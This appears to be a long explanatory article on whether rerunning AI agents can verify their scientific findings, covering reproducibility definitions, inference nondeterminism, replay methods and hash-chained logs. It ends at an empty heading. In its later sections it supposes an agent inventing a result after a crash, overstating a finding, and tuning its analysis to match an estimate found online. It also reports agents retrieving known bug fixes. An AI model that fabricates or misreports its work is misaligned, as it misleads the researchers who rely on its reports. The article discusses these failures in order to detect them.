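# Can rerunning AI agents verify a scientific claim that an agent produced?

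## What an agent's finding consists of and what it means to reproduce it

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. The model is a program trained to continue text, and it can write computer code. It issues a command to a tool, such as a code interpreter or a web search, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next command, until it writes a final answer. Researchers now use agents to search the literature, write analysis code, run experiments and draft papers. Someone who receives a finding from an agent can give the same agent the same task again, with no memory of the first attempt, and compare the two answers, which is hardly possible with a human colleague. How much the comparison establishes depends on which part of the work is repeated and which part of the finding is in doubt.

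Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that automate research, define such an agent by who does the choosing: within at least one stage of the research, the system and not a human selects the next action. A person who prompts a model once and then drives every step alone has not used an agent in this sense. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, put a similar idea into symbols. An agent follows a policy π, a rule that takes a goal G and a set of tools T and yields a sequence of actions:

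{a₀, …, a_T} ~ π(· | G, T)

The sign ~ reads "drawn from". The policy fixes the odds of each possible sequence, and a particular execution is one draw.

The model runs inside a layer of software called the scaffold, or harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the scaffold as the part that turns a model into an agent, because it handles inputs, manages tool calls and returns their results. Changing the scaffold therefore produces, in practice, a different agent, even if the model stays the same.

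A run is one complete execution of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the final report. The record of a run, called its trace, contains the instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in order. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), which has agents work on claims from published papers, keeps the execution trace of each attempt together with the generated files, the terminal logs and the agent's final analysis. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a run from its record. It writes the execution τ as a list of triples (t, a, r), where t is the name of a tool, a is the arguments the agent passed to it, and r is the result that came back. The record is R = C(τ), where C stands for whatever the logging software captures. The record can omit parts of the run. For example, if the software logs only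 tool names, the record will show that the agent ran Python twice but not which rows of the data the code deleted.

A run's environment is everything outside the model that the run depends on, including data, software packages, hardware, web pages and remote services. It can change without anyone editing the code. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, point out that the same code can yield different results in another execution environment, and that "the same data source" may hold different data next year if its owners keep updating it. One also checks the environment to see whether an agent did what it reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

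### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a table of pupils' test scores from before and after some of them had extra tutoring, along with the hypothesis that tutoring raises scores. The agent cleans the table, fits a statistical model and reports that "the effect is 0.42 and the hypothesis is supported". The effect here is a gain of 0.42 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing scores on different tests. The agent's report contains three claims, and one can be true while another is false.

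An agent's finding includes a computational claim, for example that a particular script, run on a particular machine and data file, produces 0.42. This claim could be true even if the file's columns held random numbers.

The finding also includes an analytical claim, that a sound analysis of these data supports the hypothesis. If the agent's script deleted the data for every pupil who dropped out of tutoring, it would still produce 0.42 every time, so the computational claim would hold. But the script would be comparing the most persistent tutored pupils with the whole comparison group, so some of the 0.42 might reflect persistence rather than tutoring.

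The finding also includes a claim about the world, that tutoring raises scores. Even a flawless analysis can mislead about this claim if the pupils in the table were unusual or a clerk entered their scores wrongly. And tutoring may well work even though the script has a bug. The bug removes this piece of evidence, leaving the claim as plausible as it was before the analysis.

The same data can support more than one sound analysis. Competent analysts could adjust for earlier scores or leave them out, keep the dropouts or model them separately, and defend either choice. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, account for this in a procedure for checking medical papers that draw on a US cancer registry. They first split each finding into atomic claims with one target each, so that a sentence reporting the mean,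 median and range of patients' ages becomes three claims, and an agent tries to recompute every one. Findings that it reproduces in full go on to a separate test, in which the software changes one analytical choice at a time (which patients belong to the group, which endpoint to count, which statistical model to fit), holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the conclusion changes. Liu and colleagues call a choice "consequential" if a well-justified alternative can change the medical paper's conclusions. On this view, the analytical claim requires the defensible analyses to generally support the hypothesis, so support from one of them is not enough.

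### The 2019 and 2016 definitions

Scientists had terms for repeating a study long before AI agents existed, but they use them inconsistently. The definitions with the broadest official backing come from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which an expert committee wrote at the direction of the US Congress. The committee defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. The committee treats "computational reproducibility" as a synonym for reproducibility, and in many such cases it expects results to agree nearly bit for bit. Other fields swap the two terms. In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional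 society in computer science, published a scheme that used "replicability" for studies that reuse an author's own code and data.

In the tutoring example, reproducibility settles the computational claim, and replicability, which would mean collecting scores from new pupils, bears on the claim about the world. Neither covers the analytical claim. An analyst who fits a different model to the same table has changed the steps, so this does not test reproducibility, and has gathered no new data, so it is not replication either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* counts analyzing the same raw data with other models or statistical frameworks as a "conceptual" form of computational reproducibility, in contrast to the "direct" form that reuses code and software. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* objects to equating reproducibility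 with re-computation, arguing that executing the original instructions covers only a small part of the scientific method. That seems right as a point about science, though the narrow definition is useful because one can tell fairly easily whether a result meets it.

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, had proposed a different division, into three kinds. In the restatement by Grant, Wendt and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent, Open, and Reproducible Prevention Science*, they run as follows:

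- Methods reproducibility: the same procedures, applied to the same data, give the same results.
- Results reproducibility: the same procedures, applied to a new and independent dataset, give results that corroborate the original ones.
- Inferential reproducibility: an independent replication, or a reanalysis of the original data, leads to qualitatively similar conclusions.

Inferential reproducibility includes the reanalysis that the 2019 definitions leave out, and it is by far the hardest of the three to define precisely. Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017), a summary of the paper of the same name, notes that scientists can draw the same conclusion from different data, or different conclusions from the same data even when they agree on the findings. Two readers may both accept the 0.42 and still disagree about whether it is large enough, or certain enough,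 to support the hypothesis.

Some definitions of reproducibility cover the experiment, its outcome and its interpretation together. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) builds on an account by Odd Erik Gundersen in which independent investigators use the original authors' documentation to conduct similar experiments, whose outcomes they can analyse and interpret in support of the original hypotheses. This is a little too broad for a person deciding whether to trust an agent's report, because a failure at any step from experiment to interpretation produces the same verdict. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* gives a reason to assess the steps separately. The reproducibility of methods is relatively easy to assess, whereas results from new data may differ for reasons unrelated to flaws in the original study, such as a slightly different population.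 Goodman and colleagues also cautioned against the misunderstandings that arise when people use such terms as a surrogate for "truth".

### When the method chooses its own steps

Both vocabularies take for granted that one can say what the method was. If a human economist had analysed the tutoring data, the script and the methods section of the paper would answer that question. With an agent there are two candidates. The method could be the script that the agent wrote, or it could be the process that wrote the script: this model, in this scaffold, with these instructions and tools. "Use the same method again" then asks for two different things. Running the script again should give 0.42. Running the process again gives a new script, which may adjust for earlier scores where the old one did not. Wei and colleagues locate the strain here. One reproduces a conventional computational experiment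 by rerunning code, whereas reproducing an agent's discovery means retracing a whole "discovery trajectory" that is partly random and sensitive to context. (Random sampling inside the model is only one of several causes of the variation.)

Human analysts also choose their own steps. The National Academies observe that researchers make many decisions about data selection and parameter settings during a study, and that most don't use the tools that could record those decisions. Agents improve on this in one respect, because a good trace contains every command. An agent can also be restarted from the same point with its first analysis erased, which nobody can properly do with a person. The closest older concept is repeatability, from metrology, the science of measurement. A measurement is repeatable when the same operator measures the same thing again with the same equipment, under constant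 conditions and within a short time, and the readings are close together.

How an agent reached a result does not matter if the result can be justified without knowing the process. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, recalls the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, how a scientist arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, how others evaluate it. The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, and chemists judged the structure by other means. In Mo's example, from knot theory, neural networks picked out patterns and human mathematicians then proved theorems. Once there was a proof, it did not matter that the networks were opaque. The 0.42 could be judged the same way, whatever the agent did beforehand, if the script and the data were enough to justify it.

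The justification for an empirical claim, such as a statistical finding, includes some of the history of how the agent reached it. Suppose the agent fitted forty models to the tutoring data and reported the one with the largest effect. Its final script could be identical to that of an agent that fitted a single model, but the 0.42 would be much weaker evidence. Ding and colleagues list this after-the-fact selection from many attempts among the reasons why a system that produces a manuscript has not necessarily made a discovery. Mo wants observable workflows to do the job that proof does in mathematics, with an archive of prompts, outputs, model versions, configurations and, where possible, seeds.

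### Replay, fresh-seed rerun and independent re-derivation

Once the script and the process that wrote it are distinct, there are three operations that people might mean by "running it again".

A replay re-executes the steps recorded in a run, without letting the agent make new choices. For the tutoring finding, one would take the cleaning and regression scripts from the trace, run them on the same table with the same package versions, and check whether the result is 0.42. The language model need not run. Many engineers use the word more loosely. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a system for recording and re-executing agent runs, offers four modes of replay. Its "exact" mode uses the original model weights, data, environment and container image (a packaged copy of the software). The output is identical to the byte if the original run was deterministic, but may diverge if it was not. If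 it diverges because the model sampled again, the agent has made new choices, and the run is no longer a replay in the narrow sense. Khatchadourian also applies the term to any repeated execution under a stated configuration. His "live rerun" lets the agent call its tools again, and his "controlled replay" supplies a frozen environment or a fixed policy for tool responses. He warns that a prewritten list of responses will not work if the agent makes different tool calls, so even controlled replay leaves the agent free to choose.

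A fresh-seed rerun gives the same agent the same task again and lets it make its choices anew. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, but "fresh seeds" here means new random draws, whether or not the user can set a seed. A rerun can also start partway through the task. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) describes a two-part design. First, the researchers had their agent write a research plan 30 separate times from one human-written document, and compared the candidate models and analysis strategies across the plans. They then held a plan fixed, had the agent repeat only the analysis, and compared the physical parameters it extracted. Testing the two stages separately lets the experimenter see whether variation arises in the plan or in its execution.

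An independent re-derivation reaches the result again with a different model, code, data or team, and without access to the first answer. In their study of cancer papers, Liu and colleagues give a coding agent the research question and the original data, let it choose its own approach and write a report, and then compare its conclusions with the published ones. A team that tested tutoring in other schools would change the data as well. Independence is a matter of degree, and a second model that had learned the same tendency to delete dropouts would add little.

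What each operation can test follows from a simple rule, that a repetition can expose an error only in something it allows to vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worked-out form of the rule by the psychologist Stefan Schmidt. To check that a result was not a fluke of sampling, recruit new participants and keep the rest as it was; to check that it was not an artefact, such as the product of a faulty thermometer, change the setting and the measurements and keep the way of recruiting participants. For the tutoring finding the rule gives this:

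| Operation | Held fixed | Free to vary | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Data, recorded code, the agent's choices | The execution of the code | Computational |
| Fresh-seed rerun | Data, task, model, scaffold | The agent's choices, and with them the code | Analytical, in part |
| Independent re-derivation, same data | Data, question | Model or team, code, choices | Analytical |
| Independent re-derivation, new data | Question | Data as well, and any of the above | The world |

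A fresh-seed rerun does not test the computational claim, because a new run that writes another script and gets 0.38 does not show whether the old script produces 0.42. It only partly tests the analytical claim, because it samples only the analyses this agent tends to produce. The National Academies illustrate the problem with an archery target on which three arrows sit close together in the outer ring. The shots are precise but inaccurate, and an observer who cannot see the bull's eye cannot tell. Thirty runs that all delete the dropouts would likewise agree closely on an inaccurate result.

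Some claims can be checked without rerunning the agent that produced them. *Infinity Machine* (2026), on an agent that searches for solutions to research problems, states that rerunning a session will produce different proposals. But the solution behind every published result is deposited with a program that verifies it, so anyone can check the result. Other claims, such as one about the effect of tutoring on test scores, have no such program.

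## Why two runs of the same agent differ

An agent that analyzes the tutoring table twice may delete the dropouts in one run and keep them in the other, even if the model, instructions and data are the same. Some of the difference comes from randomness that the model's designers included deliberately. Some comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and some from packages, web pages and servers that changed between the runs. A user can eliminate some of this variation, with trade-offs, but has little control over the rest.

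### Drawing a token

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the step with an imaginary customer-support agent. The model reads its context, meaning everything it has received and written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the example only four tokens matter: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

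p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even:

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

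To pick a token, the software lays these probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1 and generates a random number in that range. At temperature 1, the number 0.5 lands in the first segment, so the agent looks up the order, while 0.7 lands in the next, so the agent escalates the case. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software always takes the highest-scoring token instead. Engineers call this greedy decoding, and it uses no random number.

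A deterministic algorithm generates the random numbers by expanding a seed into a long, random-looking sequence. The same seed gives the same sequence, so sampled text can be repeated exactly. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor, gives both the same seed and checks that they write the same tokens. But the seed fixes only the random numbers, and the segments have to match as well. If the probability of looking up the order rises from 63.7% to 71% in the second run, the same random number, 0.7, picks a different token.

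With a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, the user can't check that the segments match. In a test described in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent a byte-identical request to a hosted model 50 times at a fixed seed. The request asked for a program that simulates a small artificial world. The first three replies contained three different programs, and 18 of the 50 reproduced the world exactly.

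Greedy decoding is often not available either. AWS's specification for Claude Fable 5.1 requires developers to set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it out. Anthropic tells developers to leave it out of requests to that model and to newer ones. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting. Agents built on these models therefore have to use sampling.

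### Why the order of addition changes

Greedy decoding ought to give the same text every time, and in practice it often doesn't. The reason starts with the way computers store fractions. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits together with an exponent. If a machine kept three digits, 1230 + 23.4 would come out as 1250, because it has no room for the rest of 1253.4. Rounding after every step means that the order of the steps matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example, with 1e20 standing for 10²⁰:

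(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the upper line, the 0.1 disappears as soon as the computer adds it to the huge number. The Lab also summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the correct answer, zero. A language model computes its scores from a great many such sums.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute differences in the order of addition between runs to parallel hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) runs many threads at once, and they say the order depends on how those threads are scheduled. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives results that are identical to the last bit, even though it works in parallel.

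According to the Lab, what changes is the batch. A server processes requests from many users together, because GPUs are more efficient that way, and the number of requests in a batch rises and falls with traffic. The kernels, which are the low-level routines that run on the GPU, divide up the work in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone in the batch, the kernel splits the sum between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, both units have enough to do already, so one unit adds the four numbers from left to right. The last digits of the agent's scores can therefore depend on how many strangers happened to be using the server. (The content of the strangers' requests makes no difference.)

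A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever the size of the batch and whatever else is in it. Zhao and colleagues write F_n(X)_i for the result that a kernel F gives to request i in a batch X of n requests, and require that

x_i = x′_j ⟹ F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j for all n, m, i and j.

Most of the fast kernels that servers use can give identical requests different results, depending on which batch a request is in or its position in that batch.

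A difference in the last digits usually has no effect because one token is clearly more probable than the rest, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of answers that Yuan and colleagues compared, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another hardware configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a server running Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

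Changing the hardware or batch size can change a model's output even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Yuan and colleagues tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, using the 16-bit arithmetic common on servers. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation across the combinations was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, both standard deviations fell to zero on that test, though slight variation remained on others. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that restricts the arithmetic to standardised operations so that different GPU designs produce the same bits.

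### What repeatable text costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they don't use the fastest way of dividing the work. In the Lab's speed test, 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. SGLang also generates random numbers from a seed for each request, so even sampled text repeats exactly.

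Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, object that one user's request for determinism slows everyone in the batch. When they added a single deterministic request to ten ordinary ones, SGLang's output dropped to 415 tokens a second, against 931 with eleven ordinary requests. Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes recent ones in blocks of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. It keeps the tokens that match, discards whatever follows a mismatch and resumes from there. This adds little work because mismatches are rare, and in their profiling more than half of the requests never needed a correction. With the same mix of one deterministic and ten ordinary requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second.

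CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant. It processes each new prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries up to a fixed size, which was 256 in the experiments. CoRun produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. It suits busy servers, because it was slower than those kernels when the batch held only one real request and a lot of padding.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) present a serving program with machine-checked proofs that batching, scheduling and the reuse of stored results don't change a request's scores. They also tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular serving program, by comparing raw scores bit for bit. On one of two models, every deterministic configuration they tried produced mismatches, though many such mismatches would never change a token. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons but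 is still slower than the ordinary, non-deterministic modes.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can now repeat a run exactly, but they have to keep the hardware and software the same, since neither CoRun nor Vosti guarantees identical results on another type of GPU. Users of a hosted model can't install any of these systems and depend on what the provider offers.

### What changes outside the model

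Deterministic inference guarantees the same token for the same context, but much of an agent's context comes from its tools. If a web page has changed since the last run, the agent reads different text, and the two runs have different contexts from then on. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed doesn't fix the contents of a web page or a database row. New package versions can have a similar effect, for example if a statistics library changes how it treats missing scores.

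Speed and computing power also affect results. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran the same coding tasks with six different allocations of computing resources. Agents scored 6 percentage points higher with the most resources than with the least. Moderate extra resources mostly prevented spurious crashes, while larger increases let agents solve problems that they had failed before. *EnvPilot* (2026) reports that an agent that installs software had success rates between 69.6% and 77.7% in three trials at temperature zero. Possible causes it lists are the model itself, network delays and changing replies from remote services, but the effects of these can't be separated using the trials.

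Runs can still differ when experimenters control more of the environment. *ContractBench* (2026) used a simulated clock, fixed the model versions and set the temperature to zero. Repeated runs then gave essentially the same result on 25 of the tasks. Most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks in which the agent faced expiring data or limits on how often it could call a service, and a small change of strategy could decide the outcome.

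What an agent can look up can matter more than any of this. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested agents on real software bugs whose fixes were already public. With open access to the web and to the projects' edit history, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87.1%. After Cursor closed off the history and restricted web access, it solved 73.0%. In 63% of its successes, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. Similarly, if a scientific agent runs once before a result is published and again afterwards, the second run may agree with the first because it found the first run's answer online.

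A provider may also update the model or alter its serving software without changing the name that users call. Hydari and Iqbal note that providers who accept a seed may still describe repeatability as best-effort, because their systems change in the background. Providers also eventually withdraw models. AWS lists September 1, 2027 as the earliest date on which it may retire Claude Fable 5.1. Once it does, researchers will no longer be able to check a finding by rerunning an agent built on that model there. Open-weight models have an advantage because a laboratory can archive the weights with the data.

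### How one token changes the rest of a run

A small difference in tokens can matter more for an agent than in a chat, because the agent acts on what it writes. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent that writes a database query. In one run it selects customers whose status is "active", and in another it selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by a few tokens, but they return different rows, and everything the agent does next builds on those rows.

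Text diverges in this way even without tools. Gond and colleagues compared the answers a model gave when the server processed each prompt alone with its answers to the same prompts in changing batches. The two answers typically matched for the first few hundred tokens. After the first mismatch, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long for most requests.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of how much agents' scores vary between runs. In each of 500 tasks, an agent had to fix a reported bug in a real program, and automated tests checked the fix. Three models worked in two scaffolds, each at its usual temperature and at zero, and attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each of the twelve set-ups therefore had ten scores, one per pass through the 500 tasks. The gap between a set-up's best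 and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer runs two agents once each and their scores differ by two or three points, the difference could therefore be noise.

An average over 500 tasks doesn't show how much results vary between attempts at the same task. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt when run in one of the scaffolds. Given five attempts, the agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would both succeed and fail on 37.4% of them.

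The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one example, an agent was run twice at temperature zero on the task of adding a feature to Django, a program for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the "search" run, the agent assumed it knew the right file, looked only there, and later inserted its code in a place that broke the program. In the "check" run, the agent searched the whole directory, studied the code more widely and solved the task.

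Runs still diverged at temperature zero, but later. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th. The spread of scores didn't shrink in any set-up, and it grew in some. The DeepSWE-preview agent's success rate also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, although another model did about equally well at both temperatures.

All three models were open-weight and weaker than the leading closed models of late 2026, so the size of the spread may not carry over. The pattern seems to hold for closed models, though. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models, five of them closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ten times each on 19 office tasks such as scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences had to come from the models. Runs mostly called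 the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arguments they passed to the tools were less alike, at 0.69, and 60% of the first differences between runs arose in the first two steps.

Yagubyan found that differences in the choice of tools were associated with failure, but differences in the arguments passed to them were not. This is reassuring for office tasks, where an argument may be the wording of an email, but less so for data analysis. The tutoring agent mainly uses one tool, a code interpreter, and the argument it passes is the analysis script. Two runs could therefore have a perfect score for tool order and still treat the dropouts differently.

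How far a small difference spreads depends on the task. *ARIA* (2026), which studies an agent that tests car touchscreens, reports that tasks of one to three steps ended the same way in all five runs, while tasks of more than seven steps varied. Runs of the longer tasks differed mainly in whether they finished, and those that reached a verdict agreed on it. *MemCode* (2026), which studies a system that answers questions from stored conversations, reports scores between 77.9% and 78.7% in repeated runs at temperature zero. Medical agents look less stable. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), the content of the orders that agents placed for a patient varied between runs. In three of the four set-ups, the median point at which runs diverged was the first step, so short tasks can vary too.

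### Removing variation and removing error

A laboratory could make the tutoring agent repeat itself exactly by using an open-weight model, deterministic inference and a frozen environment. This would help find faults, because if the laboratory changed one instruction and the result changed, the instruction would be the cause. But the agent would also repeat any mistake, such as deleting the dropouts. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of a serving program that is perfectly deterministic but always wrong, because it returns the same meaningless token to every request.

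Variation can also be a useful warning. If two runs treat the dropouts differently, the reader can see that the result may depend on that choice. A deterministic agent would make the same choice every time, so rerunning it would not reveal this. Of the replies to the 50 identical requests for a simulation program, only 18 were right, and the disagreement among them was a reason to check. A deterministic service would have returned the same program all 50 times, without that warning. Going by those proportions, the program would have been wrong about two times in three.

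## What replaying a recorded run shows

Replaying a recorded run can show whether the agent did the work it reported. For the tutoring finding, a checker would test whether the recorded steps lead to 0.42. An exact repetition can't show that the analysis is sound, because a deterministic agent repeats its mistakes. The checker can run only the final script, run every command the agent issued, or also have the model write those commands again.

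### The final script on the saved data

The simplest replay runs only the final cleaning and regression scripts, after the checker has confirmed that the data file and package versions are the ones the agent used. If a script uses random numbers, for example to estimate a margin of error by resampling the pupils, the checker also needs the script's seed, which is separate from the seed used to sample the model's tokens. This replay doesn't use the language model, so it still works after the provider has withdrawn the model.

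Such replays often fail before they produce a result. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites Samuel and Mietchen's figures for published biomedical notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Of 10,388 notebooks whose listed packages would install, 1,203 ran to the end without an error, and 879 of those (73%) gave the original result. The main obstacle was therefore getting the notebooks to run, and missing or unusable software libraries were the largest single cause of failure.

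A final script may also leave out earlier steps. Suppose the tutoring agent deleted the dropouts with a one-line command, saved the shorter table, and wrote a script that starts from that table. Replaying the script gives 0.42 without running the deletion.

### Every recorded command

The second kind of replay covers the deletion too. A simple program takes the model's place. Starting from the original files, it executes the tool call in each of the model's recorded outputs, in order, and compares the new result with the old one. The checker can start looking for a cause at the first step where the two results differ.

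The steps after that one are harder to interpret, because the agent chose each command based on the results it had seen. If the fourth step counted 812 pupils in the original run and 790 in the replay, the recorded fifth command responds to a number that no longer appears. A live agent might have stopped to look for the missing 22 pupils. The checker should probably do the same, unless the difference is trivial, such as a new date in a file header.

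Some tool calls, such as sending an email, are unsafe to repeat, and others, such as a web search, may never return the same result again. Replay software can return the stored result for these calls instead. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) presents a program that can do this for every model call and tool call that a developer places under its control. Its "strict replay" looks up the stored result of each step, checks that it is intact and returns it. If there is no stored result, it stops with an error. It made no outside calls in 155 test observations. Strict replay is useful for inspecting a run or testing the software around an agent, but it doesn't recompute anything, so it can't show whether the tutoring script gives 0.42. A run may be described as having "replayed successfully" even if the computer executed none of its steps again, so it helps to ask which steps were executed.

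### The model's own text

The third kind regenerates the model's outputs. The checker loads the same weights into the same deterministic serving software on the same hardware, and supplies the original instructions, sampling settings and seed. The checker then compares the new text with the record token by token. It's best to take the tool results from the record, because even one changed character would give the model a different context. The model runs again, but it makes no new choices if everything is the same, so this still counts as a replay.

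Regenerating the text adds evidence about who wrote the commands. The other two kinds of replay would work just as well on a transcript that a person had edited or made up. If a researcher removed a failed analysis from the trace, or used a different model from the one they named, the regenerated text would probably differ from the record at that point. This evidence matters for a claim that an agent found something unaided, but much less for the claim that tutoring raises scores. Users of hosted models normally can't run this check.

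| What runs again | What to store | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| The final script | Script, data, package versions, any seed in the script | The script produces the reported number |
| Every tool call | Also the starting files and every model output and tool result, in order | The recorded commands lead from the original data to the number |
| The model's outputs | Also the weights and exact model identifier, serving software, hardware details, full instructions, sampling settings and seed | The named model produces the recorded commands |

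### Showing that nobody changed the record

The checker needs some assurance that the stored files are the ones from the run. The usual tool is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single character gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same code. A hash can't restore the table of scores, so the laboratory has to keep the table as well.

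Separate hashes for each file don't reveal whether someone has removed a step from the trace or changed the order. A hash chain does, because each entry includes the one before. Slightly simplified, Syed and Silaghi's version computes a seal after each step:

z_i = H(i, s_i, r_i, z_{i−1})

H is the hash function, i is the step's position, s_i identifies the step by its input and its place in the run, r_i is the hash of its result, and z_{i−1} is the previous seal. Suppose the tutoring agent's ninth step printed 0.24 and someone later changes the record to 0.42. This changes r₉ and therefore z₉, and every later seal changes too because each depends on the one before it. A checker who has a copy of the original final seal can detect the alteration with one comparison. When Syed and Silaghi altered records in 1,470 ways, their software detected every change, and it raised no false alarms on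 120 unaltered controls.

But whoever changed the ninth step could also recompute all the later seals, making the new chain consistent. The laboratory therefore has to deposit the final seal somewhere the forger can't alter it, such as with a journal. A chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software recorded it. If the model writes that the effect is 0.42 without having run anything, the chain preserves that sentence just as it would a real result.

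It therefore matters who writes the record. K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant from the company K-Dense, keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions, while the application logs each tool call and hashes the files that the call read or wrote. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. The application can't track what a script does while it runs, so it compares the folder before and after. It labels a link between a step and a file "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have made the change, and "declared" if only the agent reported it. The hashes also show when a notebook entry cites a figure that the agent has since redrawn. But Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that the log does not yet capture the software environment, and missing software was the most common reason the biomedical notebooks failed to run.

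### What replay catches in the tutoring example, and what it passes

Suppose the agent's regression crashed and the agent made up the 0.42. When the script is rerun, it will crash again or produce a different number, which exposes the fabrication. Or suppose the agent mistakenly analyzed last year's pilot file but reported using this year's table. Rerunning the script on this year's table gives 0.31, and a log of file hashes shows which file the agent read.

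A report that claims more than the output supports is harder to catch automatically. The script might print an effect of 0.42 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.89, which is compatible with no effect, while the agent reports the 0.42 correctly but writes that tutoring "clearly raises scores". Someone has to compare that sentence with the whole output, and replay helps by confirming that the output is genuine.

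Other errors go undetected in every kind of replay. The table might have one column for the hours of tutoring that families booked and another for the hours pupils attended. If the script used the wrong column, it will do so again in the replay. The agent might have found a published estimate of 0.42 online and tried different exclusions until its own analysis gave the same answer, and every command in that run could still replay perfectly. The study's design might also be at fault. If families chose tutoring for themselves, the tutored pupils may also have had more help at home, and rerunning the code on the same pupils doesn't remove that difference.

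For the leaked estimate, however, the trace contains the web search and the discarded exclusions, so a person who reads it can find the problem even though the replay passes.

### What the transcripts held and the write-ups left out

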